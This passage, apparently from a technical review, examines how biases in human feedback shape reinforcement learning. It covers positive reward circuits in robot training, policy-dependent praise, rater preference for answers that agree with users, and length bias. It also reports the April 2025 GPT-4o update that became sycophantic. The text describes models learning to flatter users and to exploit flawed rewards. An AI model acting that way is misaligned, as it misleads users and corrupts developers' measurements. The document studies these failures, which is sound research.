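The other remedy keeps a high discount factor γ but treats the task as unending. In *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, Knox and Stone sent the robot back to the start when it reached the goal, and the program kept counting reward as if nothing had ended. Reaching the goal therefore no longer cut off future praise. If a trainer is too generous by the same amount c at every step, that generosity adds c / (1 − γ) to the value of every course of action and leaves their ranking unchanged. Real trainers are not so uniform, but in the maze, agents with a discount factor of 0.99 still succeeded about as often as those with lower ones.

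These agents had also learned to do more than follow one route. Knox and Stone started the 19 successful agents trained with a discount factor of 0.99 from each of ten squares off the usual path, and 18 reached the goal every time. When the researchers blocked the path, nine of the 19 found another way. None of the agents trained with discount factors below 0.9 found one.

The maze was small enough for the program to update its estimate of every square's value about 40 times per step. In a larger task, an agent usually has to concentrate on situations close to its current one. It then tends to stay near places where it has received praise, because they have higher estimated values than places it has never considered, which keep their starting value of zero. When Knox and Stone concentrated the updates on nearby squares in the unending maze, the median time to first reach the goal rose from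 70 steps to 250.

The researchers rejected a third option, making every reward negative so that the agent would hurry to finish. That works only if every ending is a success. If the maze had a pit closer than the goal, the agent would learn to fall into the pit, because that would end the negative rewards soonest.

In the maze with the pit, when reaching the goal or the pit ended an episode, agents with the weaker, local method of planning did better than the near-perfect planners. Knox and Stone suspect that the weaker planners were less likely to find the positive circuits. Optimizing the flawed reward less thoroughly may therefore have limited the damage it caused.

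### Praise depends on what the learner did before

People's balance of praise and blame varies with the agent they are training. In the first maze experiment, all ten trainers of agents with a discount factor of 0 gave mostly praise. At 0.99 and 1, most trainers gave mostly blame. One trainer of an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 reported that the robot barely responded to the reward key and that only punishment worked. Trainers seem to have changed their feedback when praise failed, though many could not change it enough to get the robot to the goal.

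MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, showed that people may praise or punish the same action depending on what came before. They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. They told each worker that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. A bad dog walked straight through the green, an alright dog avoided it but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. After every step, the worker moved a slider between −50 and 50, labelled from a mild electric shock to praise and treats.

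The researchers had scripted the dogs' behavior. For two rounds each dog behaved as described, and in the third they all took the alright route, so the first step of that round was the same for everyone. Trainers whose dog had been bad gave that step an average of +9.8, those whose dog had been alright gave it −18.3, and those whose dog had been good gave it −10.8. The difference between the last two groups was not statistically significant. The experiment also shows that people don't always lean toward praise, since two of the three groups punished the step on average.

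A reward model that assigns each action a fixed reward cannot represent this. MacGlashan and colleagues argue that human feedback resembles what reinforcement-learning researchers call the advantage of an action, which is

advantage = expected future reward after this action − expected future reward under the agent's current behavior

A mediocre step has a positive advantage if the dog usually does worse and a negative one if it usually does better. As an agent adopts a good action, the action's advantage shrinks toward zero, so praise for it should fade. Thomaz and colleagues saw feedback become more frequent during the first three quarters of training, which they attribute to players realizing that their feedback worked. But that count includes blame, so it doesn't show whether praise for an action fades once the robot has learned it.

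MacGlashan and colleagues designed the learning method COACH around this idea. It uses each piece of feedback directly to make the action more or less likely, rather than predicting rewards and adding them up. Mathematically, if the feedback for every action in a given situation includes the same extra amount, that amount cancels on average. General generosity should therefore do no lasting harm under the basic method, though generosity toward particular actions still would.

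"Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback" compares COACH with TAMER on a small wheeled robot. In one test, the trainer used many rapid rewards to teach the TAMER robot to stay still when it saw a ball, then taught it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer gave it a single reward, it drove forward. One reward was much less than the model had learned to predict for staying still, so the praise lowered that prediction below the predicted reward for moving. Under COACH, any reward for staying still makes the robot more likely to stay still.

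COACH learned all five behaviors the researchers tried to teach it, each in under two minutes. But the trainer was one of the researchers and deliberately used the teaching strategies COACH was built to exploit, so an untrained user might do less well.

### Praise may depend on how the learner looks

*Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (Eggers, Dai and Gombolay, 2025) tested whether people are more generous to a cute robot. The 14 participants watched recordings of a robot arm trying to pick up a soft toy and put it in the right place. An attached screen showed either a face with large, low-set eyes, which people tend to find cute, or one with smaller, higher eyes. Each participant saw four recordings with each face, two successes and two failures, and pressed keys to give praise or blame.

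Participants gave the cute robot an average of 2.65 positive responses for every negative one, compared with 1.71 for the other robot. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.061 on a one-sided test). The sample was small, the robot's gripper broke partway through, and the order in which people saw the faces affected their ratings. The study therefore offers only weak evidence that cuteness increases praise.

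The plainer robot received more praise than blame even though half of its recordings showed failures. The participants were watching recordings and knew the robot could not respond, so seeing their blame ignored would have given them little reason to stop using it. Many seemed to sympathize with both robots, and one remarked that the robot was "trying his best". A wish to encourage the robot explains the extra praise better, although a failed attempt can also contain steps that deserve praise.

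Eggers and colleagues also tried changing TAMER so that it could escape positive circuits. Their version scores how reliable a user's feedback is and, when the score falls too low, randomly turns some praise into blame. In a small simulated world where two-thirds of the feedback was positive, it did better than ordinary TAMER, though its total reward stayed below zero throughout ten attempts. Scoring the user requires a separate, correct reward for each action, which is usually unavailable when people turn to human trainers.

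## Raters who favour answers that agree with the user

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising, and adds that they think it does. If the chatbot agrees instead of correcting them, researchers call this sycophancy, which means endorsing a user's false statement or belief. If raters choose such answers more often than corrections, training on their comparisons rewards the error. As with length, comparing two answers does not cancel the bias.

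### What raters choose

Sharma, Tong and colleagues ran an early test in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They took 15,000 comparisons from hh-rlhf, a public dataset of crowdworkers' choices that the AI company Anthropic collected. For each pair, they asked GPT-4 to compare the answers on 23 features, including how truthful, friendly and well written they were and how closely they matched the user's views. They then fitted a logistic regression to estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being chosen when the other features are equal.

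The regression correctly predicted 71.3 percent of the held-out choices, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's views was consistently among the features with the largest effects, although authoritative wording mattered more in some versions of the analysis. Truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen.

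This shows that raters tended to prefer answers that agreed with the user, but not that they were choosing false answers. Users are often right, and when they are, the answer that agrees with them may be the better one. Controlling for truthfulness rules out that explanation only to the extent that GPT-4 could tell which answer was truer.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tried to separate justified from unjustified agreement. They examined hh-rlhf, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a dataset in which people from five countries choose among four answers. A language model judged whether the claims in each user's message were valid and how far each answer agreed with them. Its judgements matched the majority of three human judges 92 percent of the time in a check on 299 examples.

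| | hh-rlhf | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer agreed more | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Rejected answer agreed more | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Only the preferred answer agreed wrongly | 8.8% | 10.9% | 6.6% |
| Only the rejected answer agreed wrongly | 6.4% | 8.8% | 6.5% |

Raters in the first two datasets clearly favoured answers that agreed with the user, but this preference was much weaker when the agreement was wrong. When exactly one of the two answers wrongly agreed with the user, raters chose it about 58 percent of the time in hh-rlhf, 55 percent in Chatbot Arena and 50 percent in Community Alignment.

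Raters' preference for agreement was partly justified, since it is not an error to reject an answer that wrongly contradicts you. In 6.3 percent of Chatbot Arena pairs, the rejected answer wrongly contradicted the user and the preferred answer did not. The reverse was true in 2.2 percent. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model could still learn from such choices that agreement is good in general, but they did not train any models on the data to test this.

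Raters' preference for agreement also varied with the subject. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points and hh-rlhf raters by 3.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. When a user was wrong but had invited criticism, even Chatbot Arena voters slightly favoured the less agreeable answer.

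Personal advice is harder to check than factual claims. *ELEPHANT* (2025) compared preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for advice in three preference datasets. The preferred answers offered more emotional validation and used more indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) measured how such answers affect people. In its experiment with hypothetical conflicts, participants rated sycophantic answers 0.63 points higher for quality and were more inclined to use the system again. A company that collected only the quality ratings would have recorded an improvement, but participants also became more convinced that they were in the right, by 2.08 points, and less willing to repair the relationship, by 1.34 points.

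### How training changes the frequency of a behavior

A lean of 55 to 45 is small. Shapira and colleagues worked out when training would enlarge it. They analyze an idealized policy that exactly maximizes the usual RLHF objective, average reward minus the distance penalty weighted by β. Optimization pressure can then be written as s = 1/β. (Their paper uses the letter β for the pressure itself.)

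The ideal policy takes the starting model's probability for each answer y and reweights it by the answer's reward, r(y):

new probability of y = old probability of y × e^(s × r(y)) / Z

Z is the average of e^(s × r) over the starting model's answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. If one answer scores a point higher than another, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of 2.7 at pressure 1 and about 22,000 at pressure 10.

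Now let g be any measurable behavior. For sycophancy, g is 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects the user. The new average of g is the starting model's average of g × e^(s × r), divided by Z. Subtracting the old average gives an exact result:

change in average g = Cov(g, e^(s × r)) / Z

Cov is covariance, the average of the product of two quantities minus the product of their averages. It is positive when the two tend to be high together. Training therefore makes a behavior more common exactly when the starting model's answers that show it tend to have a higher exponentiated reward, e^(s × r), than those that don't.

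For a behavior that an answer either shows or doesn't, the formula becomes

change = p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the share of the starting model's answers that agree, m₁ is the average of e^(s × r) among the agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average among the corrections. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the model agrees half the time and close to zero when it nearly always gives the same kind of answer. A model that reliably corrects a mistake leaves training little agreement to work with.

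Under weak pressure, e^(s × r) is close to 1 + s × r, which simplifies the result again:

change ≈ s × p(1 − p) × (mean reward of agreeing answers − mean reward of corrections)

So a small amount of training increases sycophancy if agreeing answers score higher on average, and reduces it if corrections do.

### From the raters' choices to the reward gap

That gap in mean reward comes from the raters. If they choose an agreeing answer over a particular correction with probability P, the odds are P / (1 − P), and the natural logarithm of the odds is called the log-odds. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two answers' scores is the log-odds of choosing one over the other. Averaging over many pairs gives

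mean reward gap = average of ln(P / (1 − P))

Each pair in this average contains one agreeing answer and one correction, both drawn from the answers the starting model would give. Shapira and colleagues prove that the two sides always have the same sign, and their proof also shows that the two sides are equal. The result assumes unlimited comparisons, a reward model flexible enough to fit any scores, and choices that follow the Bradley-Terry rule.

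Take raters who choose the agreeing answer 55 percent of the time, about the rate in Chatbot Arena, and suppose that every agreeing answer has one reward and every correction another. The gap is ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.20. If the starting model agrees half the time, the trained policy agrees this often:

| Pressure (s) | Raters choose agreement 55% of the time | Raters choose agreement 45% of the time |
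|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 5 | 73% | 27% |
| 10 | 88% | 12% |

At pressure 1, the policy agrees with the user exactly as often as the raters chose agreement. At higher pressures, it agrees more often than that. The reward model's gap of 0.20 describes the raters' choices correctly, so the increase comes from optimizing that gap, not from an overestimate of their bias. The last column shows the same process reducing sycophancy when the raters lean slightly against agreement.

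The effect also depends on how often the model agreed with the user before training. If it had agreed only 1 percent of the time, training at pressure 10 with the 55 percent raters would have raised that to 7 percent, a much smaller change in percentage points but still a sevenfold increase.

### Why a majority does not settle the matter

Sycophancy may not grow even when most raters' choices favor agreement. In log-odds, a few lopsided losses for agreeing answers can outweigh many narrow wins.

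Suppose that raters choose nine-tenths of the agreeing answers 60 percent of the time over any correction. The other tenth are such crude flattery that raters choose them only 1 percent of the time. Overall, agreement wins 54 percent of the comparisons. But the average log-odds is

0.9 × 0.405 + 0.1 × (−4.595) ≈ −0.09

so corrections have the higher mean reward, and very weak training reduces agreement. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen however large the majority for agreement is. The mirror image is possible as well, with agreement losing most comparisons and still having the higher mean reward.

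The mean reward does not determine the direction of change either once the pressure increases. In the same example, with a starting model that agrees half the time, agreement begins to grow at a pressure of only about 0.1. By then, training has made the crude flattery rarer and the popular kind of agreement more common. At pressure 5, the policy agrees 87 percent of the time. The theorem about weak pressure guarantees a range in which the mean determines the direction, but that range may be too narrow to matter in practice.

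Rare high scores can also reverse the direction in favour of corrections. In a case based on another of the paper's examples, every agreeing answer scores 1, while nine corrections in ten score 0 and the tenth, an excellent one, scores 3. Agreement has the higher mean score, 1 against 0.3. If agreeing answers and corrections start out equally common, the share of answers that agree rises to 55 percent at pressure 0.5, then falls to 15 percent at pressure 2 as the excellent corrections become the majority.

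Real choices may also fail to fit the Bradley-Terry rule, as Xing found for votes from Chatbot Arena. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which the raters' average log-odds favors agreement by 0.32, yet the best-fitting reward model favors correction by 0.07. They also prove a safety margin. If the true and fitted probabilities all lie between δ and 1 − δ, and the fitted ones are wrong by ε on average, the reward gap must favor agreement whenever

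average log-odds > ε / (δ(1 − δ))

This condition is hard to meet when the bias is small. With probabilities between 10 and 90 percent and an average error of two percentage points, the right-hand side is 0.22. The raters in the worked example, at 0.20, would narrowly miss it, so the guarantee would not cover them.

### Selecting the best of N answers

A similar formula covers best-of-N selection, in which developers keep the highest-scoring of N answers. Let U be an answer's rank, measured as the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher. An answer with rank U beats N − 1 random competitors with probability U^(N − 1), which leads to

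change in average g = N × Cov(g, U^(N − 1))

Agreement therefore grows when the average of U^(N − 1) is higher among agreeing answers than among corrections. When N is large, nearly all the weight goes to answers at the top of the ranking. With 16 answers, one at the 99th percentile has an 86 percent chance of beating the other 15, one at the 90th percentile has a 21 percent chance, and a median answer has almost no chance.

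Selection depends on the order of the scores, not the size of the gaps between them. In the worked example, every agreeing answer outscores every correction by 0.20. The formula does not apply because it assumes no ties, and answers of the same kind tie here. Selection returns a correction only if all N answers are corrections. If each answer is equally likely to be an agreement or a correction, selection returns an agreeing answer 75 percent of the time with two answers and 94 percent with four. These percentages would be the same if the gap were 0.001.

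In practice, scores vary within each group. If both groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, the same gap of 0.20 raises agreement to only about 53 percent when N is 2.

### Testing the prediction on reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They used prompts that Sharma and colleagues had built from trivia and other factual questions. In some prompts, the user suggested an answer but said they were unsure. In others, the user challenged the chatbot's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

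For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user's position and 64 when told to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, scored the answers. The agreeing answers had a higher mean score than the accuracy-first answers on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged a first answer.

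The researchers then divided the prompts by whether the reward favored agreement or correction, and used best-of-N selection on answers from a different language model. As N increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favored agreement and fell on the others. That model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

The tilt therefore carried over from one model's answers to another's. But some match was to be expected, because the same reward model measured the tilt and selected the answers. The test also involved no raters, so it cannot show that human bias caused the tilt. The two sets of instructions may have produced different styles as well as different opinions, and a reward model might have favoured the encouraging tone. Not every prompt contained a mistake; in one, the user asked for the chatbot's favourite colour and suggested blue.

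Sharma and colleagues had earlier found that optimization sometimes reduced agreement with the user and sometimes increased it. They used the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2, trained on human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness, to pick the best of up to 32 answers. The selected answers were less likely to adopt a user's wrong suggestion or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model repeated more such mistakes, and its comments on a text depended more on whether the user liked it.

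They also tried a harder case, with 4,096 answers per question from a model instructed to be sycophantic. Selecting answers with the Claude 2 reward model made them more truthful overall. But for the most convincing misconceptions, the selected answer was still sycophantic about 75 percent of the time, compared with about 25 percent for an ideal selector that always preferred the truth.

Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training probably contributed. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures a broader kind of sycophancy, including emotional validation, at every released stage of three training pipelines. Comparisons with the earliest stage are difficult because only 15 to 48 percent of the answers from models at that stage were coherent and addressed the user's situation.

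A bias toward agreement can also come from an AI judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values that seemed likely to reward sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had a language model write grading instructions for them. For each value, they trained one copy of a small model with a judge that rewarded the value and another with a judge that rewarded its opposite. They then compared how often the two sets of copies wrongly agreed with the user. The difference grew from 0.34 percentage points after 10 training steps to 1.07 after 250, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000.

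This is direct evidence that a bias grew as training continued, though the bias was modest and no human raters were involved. When the researchers chose 20 values at random instead, the differences went in both directions.

### The smallest penalty that stops the growth

Shapira and colleagues also derive a way to block amplification without discarding the reward model. They look for the policy closest to the ordinary trained one that agrees with false beliefs no more often than the starting model did. Exactly one policy fits that description, and developers can reach it by subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief:

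λ = (1/s) × ln(m₁ / m₀), or zero if m₀ is larger than m₁

In the worked example, a penalty of λ = 0.20 cancels the reward gap at any pressure, so the policy continues to agree half the time. Every agreeing answer loses the same amount, so training still favors the better-written answers among those that agree and among the corrections. The penalty doesn't remove the sycophancy that the starting model already had.

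Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so the researchers also describe a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. This penalty prevents sycophancy from increasing on average, but it can still increase on some prompts if it decreases enough on others.

Both versions need a detector of agreement, and training must apply the penalty only where the user is wrong. Otherwise the policy would learn to contradict users who are right. Agreement can be hard to detect when an answer expresses it through selective emphasis or by leaving out an objection.

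Errors in the detector do more harm as the pressure rises. Suppose it misses one agreeing answer in five, and the missed answers keep their advantage of 0.20. At pressure 10, the policy in the worked example would agree 70 percent of the time, but the share of all answers that the detector flags as agreeing would fall from 40 to 24 percent. A developer who relied on the detector would therefore think the penalty had worked very well.

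The researchers did not test their penalty. They cite an earlier experiment in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. Nobody has yet measured whether the minimal version preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder one.

### Raters who judge answers to their own prompts

Raters may favour answers that agree with the user because they think a supportive answer is kinder, or because they share the user's mistaken belief. The second reason should have the most influence when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because someone who reveals a misconception in a prompt will probably still hold it when rating the answers.

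Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that a reward model will be more sycophantic if people rate answers to their own prompts than if they rate answers to other people's prompts. They did not test this.

The evidence from existing datasets is unclear. Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own prompts, and their strong preference for agreement with invalid moral claims fits the conjecture. But the overall preference for answers that wrongly agreed with the user was about as strong in hh-rlhf, where crowdworkers played the user. The datasets also differ in topics, instructions and the models that wrote the answers.

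Raters cannot favour answers that agree with the user only because they wrote the prompts themselves. In an experiment by Sharma and colleagues, crowdworkers sometimes preferred a persuasive sycophantic answer to a correction, even though the misconception was someone else's. They had no internet access, so some may have believed the misconception already, and the answer may have persuaded others. To test directly whether writing the prompt matters, researchers could show the same pairs of answers to the people who wrote the prompts and to people who did not.

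### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chatbot users who press thumbs-up or thumbs-down are rating answers to their own prompts. In April 2025, OpenAI used these ratings in an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become too sycophantic.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that the model's answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". The company's second, more detailed account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes answers that validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

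The company finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had concluded that there was a problem with the model's behaviour, and that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

According to OpenAI, the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. It also changed how the model handled memory and introduced fresher data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but the company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI also says that user feedback can favor agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift.

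A simple calculation shows how an added signal could have this effect. Suppose the primary signal scores corrections 0.10 above agreement, while the thumbs signal scores agreement 0.30 above corrections. If developers add the thumbs signal at a weight of 0.2, the total reward still favours corrections by 0.04. At a weight of 0.5, it favours agreement by 0.05, and training starts to increase agreement instead of reducing it. These numbers are invented because neither of OpenAI's accounts gives the real weights or gaps.

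Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may be especially prone to this bias, because users often have no corrected answer to compare with the one they are rating. If an answer confidently supports a user's false belief, the user may have no reason to press thumbs-down.

OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the update, and none of the tests it used to decide on releases checked for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to a trial in which a small number of users seemed to like it. Such trials measured, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. If that feedback favours agreement, a more sycophantic model will do better in both training and the trial, so the trial could not be an independent check.

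The episode shows that a major developer's training and testing failed to stop a change toward sycophancy large enough to force a withdrawal. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI also did not report how sycophantic the model was before and after the changes, or any results from training the same model without the thumbs signal.

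In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta tested a similar signal, the heart emoji, which users of the company's chatbot gave to about one message in a thousand. They trained a reward model to predict which answers would receive a heart, then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight given to this prediction (0, 0.1 or 0.3). The weights for helpfulness and safety were fixed at 0.7 and 0.3.

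In a live trial with at least a million prompts per version, putting a lower weight on heart reactions increased them by 9.7 percent, and a higher weight increased them by 28 percent. The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. Helpfulness scores fell more at the higher weight, while safety scores fell by similar amounts in both versions. Optimising too strongly for hearts also taught the model to end answers with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Han and colleagues did not measure whether the more cheerful versions also agreed with more false claims.

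## Raters who favour longer answers

Length is the easiest rater preference to trace from raters' choices, through the reward model, to the trained model's answers, because a program can count words, whereas someone has to read an answer to tell whether it agrees with the user. It is harder to say how much of the preference for length is an error, because longer answers often give people more information.

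### How often the longer answer wins

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found in *A Long Way to Go* that raters picked the longer answer 55.7 percent of the time in WebGPT, a dataset in which people compared long answers to open-ended questions.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites similar figures for two more datasets. A rule to choose longer answers matches 57.1 percent of human choices in Chatbot Arena and 57.7 percent in PRISM, a collection of conversations between 1,396 people and 21 language models. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) produced these figures in *Inverse Constitutional AI*. They had the language model GPT-4o-mini propose 400 rules that might explain people's choices, then apply some of them to more than 13,000 comparisons.

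Under the length rule, GPT-4o-mini picked the response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity". The percentages measure how often people chose that response, which is usually but not always the one with more words. They leave out the 3 percent of pairs where GPT-4o-mini judged that the rule did not apply. The PRISM result is notable because the dataset's creators had told the chatbots to keep their answers short. In a third set of about 520 human choices, from the AlpacaEval benchmark, the rule matched 52.2 percent, which is too close to chance to show a preference.

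The preference also varies between languages. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, it was strongest in Hindi, where people judging relevance chose the longer answer 85.6 percent of the time. *PARIKSHA* (2024), another multilingual study, found a slight preference that grew with the difference in length but weakened once the difference passed 100 words. The researchers suspect that some of the longest answers contained gibberish.

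### How training turned a small preference into long answers

Singhal and colleagues trained language models on WebGPT and on two datasets that did not use hired raters. One took its preferences from upvotes on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The other, RLCD, paired answers from a model told to be helpful with answers from one told to be unhelpful. They measured length in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes.

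| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer preferred in the data | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average length before RLHF | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after RLHF | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Wins against the starting model after ordinary RLHF | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Wins after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
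| Wins for the longest of eight untrained answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

To separate the effect of length from other improvements, the researchers sorted answers from before and after training by length into bins 20 tokens wide. If training had improved the answers in other ways, the reward should have risen among answers of similar length. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82, but the average rise within a bin was only 0.02.

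That last figure is based on little evidence, because few of the trained model's answers were as short as the original ones. The researchers therefore repeated the training with three times the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, which kept the lengths closer together. The share of the gain not due to length rose to 15 percent, which is still small. On Stack Exchange, the answers were already close to the length limit before training, so the model had less to gain by writing more.

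The researchers then discarded the reward model and rewarded length alone:

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

With the WebGPT target of 156 tokens, a 156-token answer earns a reward of 1 and a 78-token answer earns 0.5, regardless of content. When AI judges built to imitate human raters compared each trained model's answers with the starting model's, they preferred those from the model trained on this reward about as often as those from the model trained with ordinary RLHF.

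Those judges may favour length themselves, but that cannot be the whole explanation. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight answers from the untrained model produced even longer text, yet it won only about half the time. The length reward also worked less well on those datasets without the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged repetitive filler, so the model had to become more descriptive to reach the target length.

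### Why the reward model leaned so heavily on length

Among answers to the same WebGPT question, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. If lengths and scores are normally distributed, the model gives the longer of two answers the higher score about 76 percent of the time. Raters chose the longer answer only 55.7 percent of the time.

The difference between those figures does not prove that the reward model exaggerated the bias. Raters disagree about the same pair, while a reward model always ranks it the same way. If 56 percent of raters preferred the longer answer in every pair, a perfectly accurate reward model would always score the longer one higher.

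Singhal and colleagues found signs that the model relied too much on length. They tracked its predictions for each comparison during training, and it stayed unsure about most of them. When it was confident, it usually favoured the longer answer, even when people had chosen the shorter one. They suspect that a few easy examples, in which choosing the longer answer was correct, had a disproportionate influence.

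They also balanced the data so that longer answers won and lost equally often. On Stack Exchange this removed almost all of the correlation with length, and the trained model wrote shorter answers that beat those from ordinary RLHF 57 percent of the time. On RLCD the correlation hardly changed. On WebGPT it disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5 to 52.6 percent, little better than guessing, apparently because the model had relied heavily on length to predict those raters' choices.

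Once the reward favours length, the formula that Shapira and colleagues derived for sycophancy also predicts longer answers. For bell-curve distributions it becomes

rise in average length = s × correlation × spread of lengths × spread of rewards

where s is the optimization pressure and each spread is a standard deviation. With a correlation of 0.72, spreads of 40 tokens and 0.5 points, and a pressure of 5, the average answer grows by 72 tokens. (The spreads and the pressure are invented for illustration.)

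*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar increase in length for a model that summarized Reddit posts. The summaries people preferred were only slightly longer than the ones they rejected, but RLHF doubled the length of the model's summaries. People also slightly preferred summaries that copied text from the post, and RLHF doubled the overlap between summary and post.

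The researchers combined five reward models, hoping their errors would cancel. This helped with errors that differed between models, but all five favoured length, so their average did too.

Training can also strengthen a habit that the raters' choices do not favour. After Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chatbot to be helpful, about half of its answers were lists, although lists made up roughly 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. RLHF does not always make answers longer, though. A reward for factual consistency made summaries shorter and less specific, with fewer numbers.

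### Padding or information?

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) divides an answer's appeal into two parts to find out why longer answers win. Desirability covers qualities that do not depend on length, such as correctness and consistency. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, estimated by conditional entropy, a measure of how much the text adds to the question.

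Hu and colleagues conclude that length matters mainly because longer answers carry more information. In their tests, which mostly used GPT-4 as the judge, detailed answers beat ordinary ones and ordinary ones beat concise ones, but an answer pasted three times lost to the original. Their measure of information is limited because false or irrelevant details can also increase it.

Human raters also compared GPT-4's answers, written under different instructions, with two sets of reference answers. One was the standard AlpacaEval set, and the other contained answers roughly as long as the ones being tested.

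| Instruction to GPT-4 | Wins against standard answers | Wins against answers of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 29.6% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 56.0% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 58.9% |

In all three rows, matching the lengths removed nearly half of the gap from 50 percent, so length, or something that comes with it, had a large effect on people's choices. But the comparison doesn't show whether padding or information had that effect, because a reference answer of similar length has room for a similar amount of both.

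People seem to dislike padding when it is obvious. In the 2024 study by Findeis and colleagues, a rule that picked the answer with redundant information matched only 39.7 percent of choices in Chatbot Arena and 35.1 percent in PRISM. But the rule applied to only about 13 percent of pairs in Chatbot Arena and 3 percent in PRISM, so it provides little evidence about padding that is harder to spot.

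*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes a way to remove length bias, but acknowledges that users sometimes ask for more detail and that thorough explanations often deserve higher ratings than brief, vague ones.

Removing length from the reward can therefore do harm. Lamparth and colleagues describe tests by Bu and colleagues (2025) of two earlier remedies: balancing the training pairs by length, and splitting the reward into a length score and a quality score. Both weakened the link between length and reward, but they also made the reward model worse at predicting people's choices. On prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer, the reward model's failure rate more than doubled. Some of those annotators may have been wrong to want length, so not every failure is necessarily a loss of quality. In an experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, a length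 penalty also made the trained model overconfident.

The best hint that raters err in favouring longer answers comes from comparing experts with non-experts. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) analysed MultiPref, a dataset in which both groups judged the same answers. Their measure of preference runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. For wordier answers, it was 0.30 and 0.32 in two sets of expert judgments and 0.37 in both sets from non-experts. If one answer in every pair was wordier, these scores mean that experts chose it about 65 or 66 percent of the time and non-experts about 68 or 69 percent.

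That fits the idea that people who cannot judge the content judge by length instead. The difference is only about three percentage points, but it would understate the error if experts judge by length too. Experts may also need less explanation. The preference for length is clearly real and partly justified, but these studies do not show how much of it is a mistake.

### Ranking models without the effect of length

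Developers also use comparisons to rank finished models, and a preference for length can raise the rank of a model that writes more. AlpacaEval scores a model by the percentage of 805 instructions on which GPT-4 Turbo prefers its answer to that of a fixed baseline model. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed that developers could easily manipulate this score. Asking the baseline model for as much detail as possible raised its score against its ordinary answers from 50 to 64.3 percent, while asking it to be concise lowered the score to 22.9 percent.

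Their remedy is a regression that estimates how much length contributes to each win:

chance of winning = logistic(model + φ × tanh(d / σ) + instruction)

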